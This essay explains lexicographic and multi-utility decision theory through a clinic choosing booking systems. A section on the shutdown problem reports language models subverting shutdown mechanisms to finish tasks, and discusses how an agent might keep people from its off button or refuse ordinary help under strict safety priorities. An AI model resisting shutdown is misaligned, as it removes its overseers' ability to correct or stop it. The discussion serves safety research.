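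In these examples the top function records only whether something happened, but it can also record how much. If the clinic cared above all about the number of patients whose records leak, the top function could be minus that number. The clinic would then accept a larger chance of a small leak to avoid a small chance of a huge one, but it would still not accept any increase in the expected number of affected patients in exchange for points. A builder should therefore ask what the principal wants to minimise, since "no leaks" could mean minimising either the chance of any leak or the expected number of patients affected.

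Blume and colleagues sketch a proof that shows how the list arises. With n outcomes, a lottery is a point in a space of n − 1 dimensions, because the last probability follows from the others. By independence, whether X is better than Y depends only on the direction from Y to X. The directions of improvement form a cone, and by a standard result in geometry, some linear function never decreases along any of them and increases along at least one. If this function increases along all of them, it is an ordinary utility function and the proof is finished. Otherwise, we keep only the directions along which it stays constant, which span a space with fewer dimensions, and look for another function there.

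For the clinic, the mixtures of A, B and a guaranteed leak form a triangle. The procedure first finds the safety function, which leaves only the lines of constant leak probability. Along those lines it finds the points function, and then no directions remain. Three prizes never require more than two functions, because the triangle has two dimensions and each step uses up at least one.

### What the numbers in the list mean

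An ordinary utility function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. The functions in a list have more freedom. According to Blume and colleagues, one can replace u_k with any function of the form

u′_k = a₁·u₁ + a₂·u₂ + … + a_k·u_k + b

as long as a_k, the multiplier on u_k itself, is positive. In other words, one may add any multiple of a higher-priority function to a lower-priority one, but not the reverse. The added amount makes no difference to the ranking, because the agent only reaches entry k if the two lotteries tie on every earlier entry, and then the same amount has gone onto both sides.

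This limits what an evaluator can infer from the lower entries. Hausner's theorem gives no meaning to a difference in points between two systems with different leak probabilities. The points entries of A and D are 14 and 3, but adding 200,000 times the safety function to the points function changes them to −386 and −377, as in the table, without changing the preferences represented. D is then ahead on points as well as safety. The clinic may still want to know that D saves less staff time, which is a fact about the systems, but its preferences between lotteries do not set a rate for trading staff time against safety.

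Among options that tie on safety, the relative sizes of gaps in points are the same on every permitted scale. For example, the step from B-minus to B is always twice as large as the step from B to A.

### How long the list can get

With n outcomes, a list never needs more than n − 1 entries and usually needs far fewer. The five systems, each with or without a leak, give the clinic ten outcomes, but two entries are enough because the clinic refuses only one kind of trade. *A Study of Lexicographic Expected Utility* (Fishburn, 1971) traces the levels of the list to classes of preference gaps. The clinic has two classes, gaps in safety and gaps in points. A gap in points can outweigh another if its probability is high enough, but no gap in points can outweigh a gap in safety.

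Shakerinava and colleagues show that two entries are enough for any number of outcomes if the principal regards one disaster as so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every safe lottery, and if the principal's preferences among safe lotteries satisfy continuity. Each safe outcome then gets the pair (0, u′), where u′ is an ordinary utility function, and the disaster gets (−1, 0). They also apply such lists to sequential decisions.

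Without a condition like this, an infinite set of outcomes can require an infinite list. For example, a principal might rank an infinite series of harms and accept no added chance of any harm in order to reduce the chance of those further down the series. Each harm then needs its own entry, so no finite list is long enough. Shakerinava and colleagues state Hausner's theorem too strongly when they say it gives a finite list for any set of outcomes. Blume and colleagues note that keeping the list finite requires an extra axiom, and Nakamura describes the utility that follows from Hausner's own axioms as infinite-dimensional. This shouldn't be a problem for someone building a booking agent, but it could arise for a principal with an open-ended set of rules.

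### Numbers that include infinitesimals

You can also keep a single score but use a different kind of number. If you add any positive real number to itself often enough, the sum will exceed any other real number. Mathematicians call this the Archimedean property. Some larger number systems lack it because they contain infinitesimals, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. If ε is an infinitesimal, the clinic can score a system as ε × points − leak probability. A scores 14ε − 0.0020 and D scores 3ε − 0.0019. D scores higher because 11ε is smaller than the 0.0001 difference in risk, and it would be smaller than any other difference in risk too.

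*Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty* (Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel, 1991) cites a result by Marcel Richter that any complete and transitive preference has a utility function with values of this kind. Rizza shows that uncountably many very simple formulas with such values represent the lexicographic order of the plane, which no real-valued formula can represent. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* extends the approach to some incomplete preferences.

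These utilities are convenient in proofs, but they do not save a programmer any work. Ordinary computer arithmetic has no infinitesimals, and setting ε to one millionth is equivalent to using a penalty of one million. The agent would again choose A over D if their leak probabilities differed by less than 0.000011. To avoid this, the program has to store the multiple of ε separately from the rest of the score, which gives the two entries of Hausner's list.

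### Putting the order in beliefs

Hausner's list has one set of probabilities and several utility functions. Blume and colleagues (1991) instead give a person one utility function and an ordered list of beliefs, which they call a lexicographic probability system. The person compares two options by their expected utility under the first belief and uses the next belief only if the options tie.

Their example is a bet on a die that could conceivably land on an edge. Under the main belief, each of the six faces has probability 1/6. Under the backup belief, each of the twelve edges has probability 1/12. The first bet pays v dollars if the die shows a 1. The second pays $1 if it shows a 2 or lands on any edge. The bettor wants more money. If v is above 1, she prefers the first bet. If v is exactly 1, the bets tie under the main belief, and the chance of an edge makes her prefer the second. No value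 of v makes the bets equally good, so continuity fails, even though she would trade any sum of money for a large enough chance of a larger sum.

Such beliefs let a person take very remote events into account without giving them any weight against likely ones. In the ordinary theory, an event with probability zero does not affect the calculation, so a person may be indifferent between two options even though one is better in that event and no worse in any other. If every event has a positive probability somewhere in the list, she will choose the better option. Blume and colleagues derive these beliefs by requiring continuity only among options that differ in a single state of the world. *Generalized Subjective Lexicographic Expected Utility Representation* (Cruz Sanchez, 2016) allows infinitely many levels of belief.

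The clinic's managers give leaks a definite probability and put them first because of how bad they are, so this model does not fit the clinic, even though leaks are rare. If the managers considered a leak infinitely less likely than a normal year, they would compare the systems in normal years first and choose A, and the risk of a leak would only break ties. When a principal says that some event comes before everything else, the builder has to find out whether the priority concerns how much the event matters or how plausible it is.

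A principal can, however, put the bad cases at the top of the list of beliefs. Kambhampati (2026), in *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms*, studies a principal who must design an auction or a menu of products without knowing how much the buyers will pay. The principal's main belief covers only the cases in which the chosen design earns least. Using this belief alone amounts to maximising the minimum payoff, which often leaves many designs tied. Some of the tied designs do worse than another design in some cases and better in none. Further beliefs, which together cover every case, eliminate these inferior designs.

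Kambhampati also connects these beliefs to ordinary probabilities by combining the list into a single belief, with a small weight on each later entry. As the weights shrink towards zero, an optimal design eventually earns a higher expected payoff than any given non-optimal design. How small the weights have to be can depend on the non-optimal design, just as the size of the clinic's penalty depends on the menu.

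## Choosing under risk when one attribute always comes first

An agent that follows an ordered list of utilities compares points only when two options have exactly the same leak probability, and real leak probabilities almost never match exactly. Four of the clinic's five systems share the figure 0.0020 only because the example is simple. If a closer audit put A at 0.0020001, the agent would have to rank B above A, even though A scores one point more. With realistic figures, points would hardly ever decide a choice, and the agent would in effect minimise the probability of a leak.

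By choosing D, the clinic already gives up 11 points to avoid one leak in ten thousand years. If the options included keeping no electronic records, which would carry no chance of a leak, the agent would have to recommend that instead. Managers who say that patients' privacy always comes first may not intend these results.

### Why it makes no difference that some risk already exists

The clinic might try to avoid this problem by refusing only to move from no risk to some risk. Since every booking system carries some risk, the clinic could then treat risks of 0.0019 and 0.0020 as practically the same.

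Independence rules that out. D has a 0.0019 chance of a leak and a 0.9981 chance of running safely. A has a 0.0020 chance of a leak, which we can split into 0.0019 and 0.0001. Both systems therefore share a 0.0019 chance of a leak, and by independence this shared part cannot affect their ranking. Without it, we are comparing D running safely for certain with a lottery that has roughly a 0.0001 chance of a leak and otherwise gives A running safely. Under the condition from the previous section that Shakerinava and colleagues call Safety First, any chance of the disaster makes a lottery worse than every safe one, so D is better.

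So a principal who would refuse a 0.0001 chance of a leak when a safe system was available must also refuse an increase from 0.0019 to 0.0020. Someone who refuses the initial risk but accepts the increase violates independence as well as continuity, so no ordered list of utilities can represent their preferences. An agent acting for that person needs a looser rule, but the looser rules also have defects.

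### Prohibitions when nobody is certain

Moral philosophers have argued about the same difficulty in theories that forbid certain acts, such as killing an innocent person, however much good those acts would do. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, asked how such a prohibition applies when we don't know whether an act falls under it. In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. We can save them only by shooting him, and we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose.

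In *Here, I refute lexical priority theories in ethics*, which restates a paper he published in 2010, Michael Huemer considers how an absolute prohibition on wronging an innocent person could apply under risk. If we forbid any chance of wronging an innocent person, we forbid almost everything. We would have to close the criminal courts, for instance, because any conviction might be mistaken. If we forbid only what is certain to wrong an innocent person, the prohibition will almost never apply. The remaining option is to forbid acts whose probability of wronging an innocent person exceeds some threshold, and Huemer's objection to this option has caused the most trouble for lexical priority theories.

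Suppose a court may punish anyone who is at least 95 percent likely to be guilty. Two defendants are each 96 percent likely to be guilty, so the court may punish each of them. But if the cases are independent, the chance that at least one defendant is innocent is 1 − 0.96² = 7.84 percent, which is over the 5 percent limit. Whether the court acts permissibly seems to depend on whether we count the two punishments as one act or two.

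Aboodi, Borer and Enoch (2008), in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty*, defend the threshold for prohibitions based on what an individual is entitled to object to. Each defendant bears a 4 percent risk of wrongful punishment, but no individual bears the combined 7.84 percent risk, so no one is entitled to object to it.

Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, replies with the case of a single patient who has three conditions, each needing a drug that might harm her. If each drug carries a 4 percent risk, her total risk is about 11.5 percent, so the puzzle arises even with one patient. The defence wouldn't suit the clinic anyway, because the clinic wants to avoid leaks altogether, not just to limit each patient's exposure.

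In 2008, Patrick Hawley proposed eliminating every option whose risk exceeds the threshold and then choosing among the rest. Lee-Stronach tests this rule on a doctor who must treat thirty patients. Each has a 90 percent chance of tolerating only drug A and a 10 percent chance of tolerating only drug B. The chance that A suits all thirty is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, so giving everybody A has about a 96 percent chance of harming someone. If the threshold is 95 percent, Hawley's rule eliminates that plan. Every plan that uses B is riskier, so the rule leaves the doctor with no options, even though giving everybody A is the best available treatment.

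Critics of absolute priorities have often represented them by treating a violation as infinitely bad. *How to Model Lexical Priority*, by Martin Smith, describes a doctor with three medicines that would each cure a patient but have a 0.2, a 0.01 and a 0.00000001 chance of killing him. If his death is an infinite loss, any positive chance of it is an infinite expected loss, so the three medicines are equally bad and the doctor may pick any of them. An ordered list avoids this result by giving each death a finite value in the first entry, so the doctor must choose the medicine with the smallest risk.

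Lee-Stronach proves in *Morality, Uncertainty* that a rule cannot meet four conditions at once if it judges each act by its own risk alone. The rule must give a verdict on every act, permit some risky acts, forbid some others, and reach the same verdict on morally equivalent conduct, such as two punishments and a single act with the same combined risk. A rule that compares the available acts by an ordered list can meet all four. In Huemer's case, the expected number of wrongful punishments is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, whether we count the two punishments as one act or two.

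Strict priority is therefore consistent, and the charge of inconsistency applies to thresholds. But strict priority is still open to the objection that it is too cautious. Lee-Stronach accepts that under a strict ordering even the slightest prospect of doing right takes priority over any prospect of doing good, however certain. He defends this by arguing that some benefits have value only if we obtain them without wronging anyone. That is plausible in his example of a society that could secure its happiness by torturing a child, but much less plausible for the clinic, since the staff hours that a booking system saves are still worth having if the records later leak.

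### Ignoring very small probabilities

Many people would drive to a pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, even though the drive has a tiny chance of killing somebody. If protecting lives always comes before relieving pain, they should stay at home, no matter how many friends have headaches. A natural way to avoid this conclusion is to ignore very unlikely possibilities.

Lee-Stronach applies this remedy to an official who may raise a speed limit. If she raises it, there is a 0.001 chance that the public will be careless, which would reduce safety by 1000 units. If she keeps it, the chance of carelessness is 0.45, but safety would fall by only 2 units. The expected losses are 1 and 0.9, so under strict priority for safety she should keep the limit. In Lee-Stronach's illustration, the official instead ignores any possibility that is less than 1/99 as likely as the most likely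 one. She therefore ignores the 1000-unit loss and raises the limit.

But all of the danger from raising the limit lay in the possibility she ignored, and on these figures that danger was the greater one. Lee-Stronach defends thresholds as policies. People with limited time and information may protect safety better if they ignore some remote possibilities, and the right threshold depends on the stakes. This is a good reason for an official to ignore conspiracy theories, but a weaker one for a program that can easily multiply 0.001 by 1000. With the same threshold, the clinic's agent would ignore leaks, because a leak is about 1/499 as likely as a year without one.

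Martin Smith raises a further problem. The answer depends on how finely we divide the possibilities. Suppose ten pills in a pile of ten million are poisoned and the rest relieve headaches, and we ignore any outcome with a probability below one in five million. The chance of handing a friend a poisoned pill is one in a million, so we must consider it. But if we list each poisoned pill as a separate outcome, each has a probability of one in ten million and we may ignore them all. If we list every harmless pill separately too, we ignore every possible outcome. Lee-Stronach's threshold avoids this last result because it always keeps the most likely outcome, but finer divisions can still change which other outcomes it keeps.

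The clinic's agent could make the same mistake with time periods. A yearly leak probability of 0.0020 is about one in 180,000 per day. An agent that ignored any probability below one in 100,000 would consider leaks when planning by the year but not by the day.

Smith proposes measuring small risks by how much explanation an outcome would need. A fatal crash on a short drive, with a sober driver and a sound car, would need an explanation, such as failed brakes or somebody running into the road. Drawing a poisoned pill from a pile that contains one needs no special explanation. We may then ignore the crash but not the pill, and dividing the pile more finely makes no difference, since drawing one poisoned pill is no stranger than drawing any other. The drawback is that an agent would treat two deaths differently even if they were equally probable. A builder would also have to rank possible leaks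 by how abnormal they are, and the clinic's leak statistics contain no such ranking.

### Tolerance and slack

An agent can ignore small differences between probabilities instead of ignoring small probabilities. Suppose the clinic treats two systems as equally safe if their leak probabilities differ by no more than 0.0005, in which case it chooses the one with more points. A supplier offers three new systems. E has a leak probability of 0.0020 and 3 points, F has 0.0016 and 2 points, and G has 0.0012 and 1 point.

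The clinic prefers E to F, because they differ by only 0.0004 in risk and E has more points. It prefers F to G for the same reason. But E and G differ by 0.0008, which exceeds the tolerance, so the clinic prefers G, the safer system, to E. These preferences form a cycle, which violates transitivity, and whichever system the agent picks, the clinic prefers another. A smaller tolerance doesn't help, because one can always construct a series of options in which the difference between neighbours is within the tolerance but the difference between the first and last is not.

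The agent can avoid the circle by comparing every system with the safest one available. With a slack of 0.0005, it keeps every system whose leak probability is within 0.0005 of the lowest and picks the one with the most points. G has the lowest leak probability, 0.0012, so the agent keeps F and G and chooses F. Shakerinava and colleagues cite a planning algorithm by Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib (2015) that also allows each objective some slack.

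Now suppose the supplier withdraws G. The safest remaining system is F, at 0.0016, so E falls within the slack and the agent chooses E. Removing a system that the agent was not going to buy has changed its choice from F to E. A supplier who earns more on E could exploit this by leaving G out of the catalogue. The agent's behaviour is also hard to judge, because no fixed ranking of E and F is consistent with both choices.

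Rounding leak probabilities before comparing them restores a fixed ranking. If the clinic rounds to the nearest 0.001, G counts as 0.001 and the other two as 0.002, so it ranks G first, then E, then F. The boundaries are arbitrary, though, because 0.0014 and 0.0016 count as different while 0.0016 and 0.0024 count as the same. Rounding also conflicts with independence. A coin toss between E and G has a leak probability of 0.0016, and a coin toss between F and G has one of 0.0014. These round to 0.002 and 0.001, so the clinic prefers the toss with F, even though it prefers E to F.

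The table compares these rules with a fixed cap and with a finite penalty like the one in the previous section.

| Rule | Choice from E, F and G | Choice from E and F |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | G | F |
| Tolerance of 0.0005 between pairs | None: each loses to another | E |
| Slack of 0.0005 from the safest system | F | E |
| Rounding to the nearest 0.001 | G | E |
| Cap of 0.0018 | F | F |
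| Penalty of 2,000 per leak | E | E |

### Caps and limited benefits

An agent with a cap rejects every system above a certain leak probability and picks whichever of the rest has the most points. The cap doesn't depend on which systems are available, and managers can understand it. If every system exceeds the cap, the agent should take the one least likely to leak, or it will end up in the same position as Hawley's doctor.

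Once a system's leak probability is under the cap, however, lowering it further doesn't affect the choice. With a cap of 0.0018, the agent will choose a system with a leak probability of 0.0017 over one with no risk if the riskier system has slightly more points. The builder also has to decide whether the cap applies to each system or to the whole plan. If an agent installs systems at fifty independent branches, each with a 0.0018 probability of leaking within a year, the chance that at least one leaks in that year is about 9 percent. If the managers care about that total, the cap has to apply to the whole plan.

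One can also defend absolute priorities with ordinary expected utility theory by limiting the total value of the benefits, as Lazar and Lee-Stronach do in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*. In Martin Smith's illustration, each additional headache matters less than the one before. One headache has a disvalue of 1, two have 1½, three have 1¾, and no number reaches 2. If a death has a disvalue of 2, no number of headaches is as bad as a certain death.

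Suppose the clinic scales its points so that no gain can be worth more than 1, and counts a leak as a loss of 20,000. Adding 0.0001 to the leak probability then lowers the expected score by 2, which is more than any gain can offset, so D beats A on any scale of this kind. Adding one in a million lowers it by only 0.02, which a good system might well offset. The clinic therefore refuses every trade that adds more than 1 in 20,000 to the leak probability, and accepts a smaller increase only if the gain outweighs the expected loss.

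This is close to what many people seem to mean by an absolute priority, and a single utility function can represent it. The clinic has to give up its claim to accept no added risk, and accept that a large gain in staff time is worth less when it comes on top of other gains. Smith objects that, for headaches, this means giving different weight to different people's wellbeing. The objection is weaker against a clinic that counts hours of staff time.

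### Rules about actions

Some priorities concern what the agent does, whatever the probability of the outcome. For example, the clinic could forbid its agent to send patients' records to any server outside the clinic's network. Among the systems that comply, the agent can maximise an ordinary utility function that gives a leak a large but finite disutility. A compliant option usually exists, and many options comply equally well, so the rule doesn't decide every choice by itself, whereas strict priority for low leak probabilities does. Such a rule also fits the finding, discussed earlier, that people's protected values often concern actions.

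Such a rule gives the agent no reason to prevent leaks by other routes. It also depends on how the forbidden action is described. An agent forbidden to export records might still install a tool that exports them. And the agent can be uncertain whether an action is forbidden, for example if it does not know where a supplier keeps its backups. This is the skier's problem again, so the builder has to resort to a threshold or a comparison of risks.

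Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, tries to combine a filter with probabilities. He notes that if some benefit can outweigh a small risk of violating a duty, a larger benefit should seemingly outweigh a larger risk, which absolutists deny. His theory, Filtered Maximization, gives outcomes a "duty value" and uses it to filter out some acts. He argues that four leading alternatives each fail at least one of five requirements for a decision rule of this sort. Filtering appeals to a builder because it keeps the forbidden trade out of the calculation and leaves the rest to ordinary expected value.

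### Decisions in sequence

An agent that acts repeatedly needs a policy, a rule that picks an action for every situation it might be in. The standard model is the Markov decision process, in which the agent's current state and action determine, at each step, the probabilities of the next state and of any reward.

Shakerinava and colleagues extend ordered utilities to such processes with an axiom they call Memorylessness. It requires that an event which has already happened doesn't change the principal's ranking of what might follow, unless the event ends the story, in which case nothing that follows matters. Together with Safety First and the axioms already described, it yields a simple way to calculate the utility of a sequence. Let e be an event that neither causes the disaster nor ends the process, and let τ be whatever follows it. Then

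u(e, then τ) = (u₁(τ), (1 + u₁(τ))·r(e) + γ(e)·u₂(τ))

Here r(e) is the reward for event e, and γ(e) is a positive multiplier, such as a discount for delay. The safety entry u₁(τ) is minus the probability of a disaster, so 1 + u₁(τ) is the probability of avoiding one.

Suppose an agent earns 5 points this month. Next month it faces a 10 percent chance of disaster and otherwise earns 4 points. Without discounting, next month has utility (−0.1, 3.6), and the two months together have utility (−0.1, 0.9 × 5 + 3.6) = (−0.1, 8.1). The 5 points count for only 4.5 because a disaster next month would cancel them.

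A builder should check whether the principal agrees with that cancellation. Safety First treats all histories that end in the disaster as equally bad, whatever the agent achieved beforehand. The clinic may well think that hours saved before a leak still count, in which case the first month contributes the full 5 points and the second entry is 8.6. This can change which of two equally safe policies ranks higher if one earns its points early and the other late.

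Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the calculation with an agent that has four moves on a small map. Leaving any of three coloured squares carries a 0.1 chance of disaster. From the green square, the agent gives up a large reward on the right because the left is safer. From the red square, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right and collects the reward. The second entry, the reward, affects the choice here because the designers gave all three squares exactly the same risk. If the risks were estimated, the agent would only minimise danger.

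Their main result about policies is that a finite process with ordered utilities has a deterministic policy that is best from every starting state, just as an ordinary decision process with a single reward does. The proof assumes that every entry in the list is discounted, but the safety entry in the formula above isn't. For a task with a fixed number of steps, however, the agent can work backwards from the last step, choosing the action with the best pair of values in each state, and it never needs to randomise.

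Constrained decision processes lack these properties. Here the agent maximises one expected total while keeping another within a limit. Suppose the clinic caps the leak probability at 0.00195 and lets the agent toss a coin. Only D meets the cap, and it scores 3 points. A coin toss between A and D has a leak probability of exactly 0.00195 and averages 8.5 points, so the agent should toss the coin. If the coin selects A, the clinic gets a system that the cap would have excluded if the agent had proposed it directly.

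If a principal prefers an even mixture of A and D to D itself, independence requires that they also prefer A to D. Under the cap, however, they prefer D to A, because the cap excludes A. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, constrained processes behave oddly because they violate independence as well as continuity, while ordered utilities violate only continuity.

The best action can also depend on where the agent started. Suppose an agent has to move a clinic's records in two batches, and the clinic caps the expected number of leaks at 0.001. Moving a batch quickly adds 0.001 to that number and saves 12 hours for the first batch or 10 for the second. Moving a batch slowly adds no risk and saves no time. An agent that starts with both batches should move the first quickly and the second slowly, but an agent that takes over when only the second remains should move it quickly. An agent with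 strict priority for safety would move every batch slowly in either case.

Caps can still be useful. A builder who wants to avoid the coin toss can apply the cap to each option separately. One who worries about the starting point can have the agent keep a record of the risk it has already taken, though an agent with ordered utilities needs no such record.

### Learning with ordered objectives

Planning by working backwards requires the agent to know the probabilities. Reinforcement learning programs use experience to estimate either these probabilities or the value of each action directly. Shakerinava and colleagues don't propose a learning algorithm but point to several. Skalse, Hammond, Griffin and Abate (2022) developed a family of algorithms for ordered objectives, some of which learn the value of each action while others adjust the policy directly. They proved convergence results and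 tested the algorithms on benchmarks. Hahn and colleagues (2021) did related work on ordered lists of logical requirements, and Zhang and colleagues (2022) applied an ordered method to city driving.

Learning makes ties even rarer. A program's safety estimates for two equally safe actions will differ slightly because its experience is finite. If the program acted on those differences, random error would decide its choice and it would never reach the second objective. In practice, a learner that estimates safety from samples therefore needs some tolerance, which has the side effects already described. The builder should set this tolerance to reflect the error in the estimates and shrink it as the program gathers data. A tolerance that instead reflects how much risk the principal will trade needs the principal's agreement.

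The existing algorithms also tend to add up each objective separately. Shakerinava and colleagues' formula is more general, because the probability of a later disaster affects how much an earlier reward counts. If the principal wants a disaster to cancel earlier gains, a learner that keeps separate totals can choose the wrong policy among equally safe ones. Shakerinava and colleagues say that optimising ordered objectives is still challenging, and that priorities that allow no trade-offs may be fairly uncommon in practice.

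### Shutting down on request

One proposed use of absolute priority is in AI agents that must let people switch them off. The shutdown problem is to design an agent that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise does its work competently. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that ordered utilities solve this problem.

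Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. An agent that maximises expected utility will do this whenever finishing is worth more to it than complying.

A fixed bonus for complying with a shutdown works only if the agent has few enough tasks left. Suppose the bonus is 100 and each finished task earns 3. An agent with 33 tasks left complies, because evading the shutdown would earn it only 99, but an agent with 34 tasks left evades, because it would earn 102. A larger bonus only raises the number of tasks at which the agent starts to evade.

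If the bonus for complying is infinite, the agent always complies, but it can't rank the compliant options. Shutting down after saving a colleague's file and shutting down after deleting it would both score infinity. The agent can rank them if it uses a pair of utilities, where the first records whether it complies and the second records the value of its work. No amount of work then outweighs compliance, and among compliant options the agent still prefers the one that saves the file.

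Benavoli and colleagues add that the first entry must depend on what the human has said. An agent that values being switched off for its own sake will try to cause a shutdown, and one that values staying on will try to prevent it. So the agent should count shutting down or staying on as better only when the human has asked for it. They concede that this is hard to learn from data about people's preferences, which is how developers commonly train language models. They therefore describe the preferences a safe agent should have but leave open how to instil them.

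The result also depends on how the first entry is defined. If it were the probability that the agent obeys every future instruction to shut down, the agent would have a reason to keep people away from the shutdown button, because it can't disobey an instruction it never receives. It might also spend all its time checking the wiring, since each check could make a failure slightly less likely. Benavoli and colleagues instead apply the priority to the agent's acts once an instruction has been given. An agent that has just received a clear order usually has many ways to carry it out, and these tie exactly on the first entry, so the agent can choose among them based on its other work.

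They suggest that an AI system could give its system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys it, strict priority over users' requests. The models that Schlatter and colleagues tested had no such ordering. Most of them resisted shutdown more often when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message.

A strict ordering would work better for some instructions than for others. An instruction to reply in French leaves many acceptable replies, and the system can use the user's other wishes to choose among them. An instruction never to contribute to anyone's death is harder to follow if the system applies it to probabilities, because almost all medical or travel advice has some chance of contributing to a death. A system that gave every such chance strict priority would refuse to help or keep looking for slightly safer answers.

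## Representing options that cannot be ranked: sets of utilities and sets of probabilities

An ordered list of utilities ranks every pair of options, so it can't describe managers who have no view on how to weigh staff time against waiting. To isolate that problem, suppose for now that the clinic is choosing only among A, B, B-minus and C, which all have the same leak probability. Of the six possible pairs, the clinic ranks only the pair B and B-minus.

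The clinic can rank some lotteries too. Suppose the managers judge a lottery by its average score on each scale, and count one lottery as at least as good as another when it scores at least as high on both. A coin toss between A and B-minus averages 7 for staff time and 5.5 for waiting. C also scores 7 for staff time but 5.9 for waiting, so the clinic prefers C to the toss.

### Aumann's one-way function

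Von Neumann and Morgenstern had doubts about completeness. They suggested that a theory without it would need a utility with several dimensions, but they didn't develop one. Aumann objected to the axiom more strongly. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) reports that he thought none of the axioms described real people well, but only completeness was hard to accept even as a standard of rationality. Some comparisons are too complex to judge, and others concern situations a person will never face.

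Aumann looked for a single function u that is consistent with whatever preferences the person has. If X is better than Y, then EU(X) must be greater than EU(Y), and if they are equally good, the two expected utilities must be equal. The converse does not hold, because if X and Y are incomparable, their expected utilities can be in any order. Economists now call such a function an Aumann utility.

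The clinic has many of them. The table shows two, which are both weighted averages of the scores.

| System | Staff time | Patient waiting | Weights 0.5 and 0.5 | Weights 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 7.00 | 6.40 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 6.50 | 6.80 |
| C | 7 | 5.9 | 6.45 | 6.34 |
| B-minus | 4 | 7 | 5.50 | 5.80 |

An agent would select A with equal weights and B with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. Both functions rank B above B-minus and C above the coin toss, so both agree with every ranking the clinic makes. Any two positive weights produce an Aumann utility, but staff time alone does not, because it gives C and the toss the same value of 7 although the clinic prefers C.

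An Aumann utility is useful to an agent that only needs to avoid contradicting its principal, but nobody can recover the principal's preferences from it. A second clinic might actually count a point of waiting as equal to a point of staff time, and therefore prefer A to B. The equal-weights function fits both clinics. An evaluator with only that function would mark an agent down for choosing B, which is right for the second clinic but wrong for the first.

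Aumann's theory also requires continuity, but in a weaker form than usual. If every mixture of X and Y, however little X it contains, is better than Z, then Z must not be better than Y. The clinic violates this condition once D is available again. It prefers every mixture of D and B-minus to B, but prefers B to B-minus itself, so no Aumann utility can be consistent with both preferences.

In 1964, Aumann published a correction stating that Theorem B of his original paper was false as it stood and that Theorem C needed a corresponding change. Theorem B does hold if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under stronger continuity assumptions. A further note, *Another corrigendum to utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2019), fixes an error described as minor on the Econometric Society's *Online Comments* page. These corrections don't affect the example of the four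 systems, because two linear functions define the clinic's preferences among them and we can check the weighted averages directly.

### Keeping the whole set of utilities

An agent can avoid losing information by keeping several functions instead of choosing one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, represent a principal by a set U of utility functions such that

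X is at least as good as Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y) for every u in U.

A multi-utility representation uses a set of utility functions. Options X and Y are equally good if every function in the set gives them the same expected utility. They are incomparable if some functions give X a higher expected utility than Y and others give it a lower one.

Representing the first clinic's preferences takes two utility functions, one for staff time and one for waiting. They rank A and B in opposite orders, so the two options are incomparable. The second clinic counts the points equally, so one function is enough to represent its preferences, and the agent can now tell the two clinics apart. Maximising an Aumann utility always produces an undominated option, but only the whole set of functions identifies every undominated option, which here are A, B and C.

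Dubra and colleagues proved that preferences over lotteries have a multi-utility representation if and only if they satisfy transitivity, independence and a form of continuity. The theorem covers lotteries over any finite set of outcomes and over many infinite ones, such as all sums of money between two limits.

The continuity axiom has to change because the usual version can fail even without any refusal to trade. Suppose a supplier offers an excellent system that scores 10 on both scales. The clinic prefers it to B, and B to B-minus, so the usual axiom requires some mixture of the excellent system and B-minus to be exactly as good as B. A mixture matches B's staff time score when the excellent system has a probability of 1/6, and B's waiting score when that probability is 1/3. Between those two values the clinic can't rank the mixture against B, and no mixture is exactly as good as B.

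Dubra and colleagues instead require rankings to hold in the limit. If one sequence of lotteries approaches X, another approaches Y, and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then X must be at least as good as Y. The clinic's preferences satisfy this condition among the four systems but violate it when D is also an option, because of the same mixtures of D and B-minus.

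Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. The preferences don't change if we multiply a function by a positive number, add a constant to it, or include weighted sums of the functions in the set, as long as no weight is negative. Including these sums is harmless because if every function in the set favours X, so does every such sum. By the uniqueness result, two sets represent the same preferences exactly when these operations, together with taking limits, expand them to the same largest set.

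The agent has to check only staff time and waiting, because together they represent the same preferences as the infinitely many weighted averages between them.

Utility functions that are closer together leave fewer pairs of options unranked. If the managers decided that a point of waiting is worth at least 1 and at most 1.5 points of staff time, the agent would use two utility functions, one for each of those rates.

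| System | Staff time + waiting | Staff time + 1.5 × waiting |
|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 16 |
| B | 13 | 17 |
| C | 12.9 | 15.85 |
| B-minus | 11 | 14.5 |

The clinic could now rank five of the six pairs, and only A and B would remain incomparable. If the managers narrowed the range to a single rate, the set would shrink to one function and their preferences would be complete.

The theorem has limits when there are infinitely many possible outcomes. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, answers a question that Dubra and colleagues left open about lotteries with finitely many prizes drawn from an infinite set of outcomes. Under the matching continuity condition, a multi-utility representation always exists if the outcomes can be listed, but can fail to exist if they can't. This limit doesn't affect a booking agent, which will only ever describe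 finitely many outcomes.

### Keeping a set of probabilities

The managers know how each system performs and still can't rank A and B. A principal may also be unable to rank options because it doesn't know how likely their outcomes are. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where we know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where we don't. Bewley made the distinction precise in a paper he circulated in 1986 and published in 2002.

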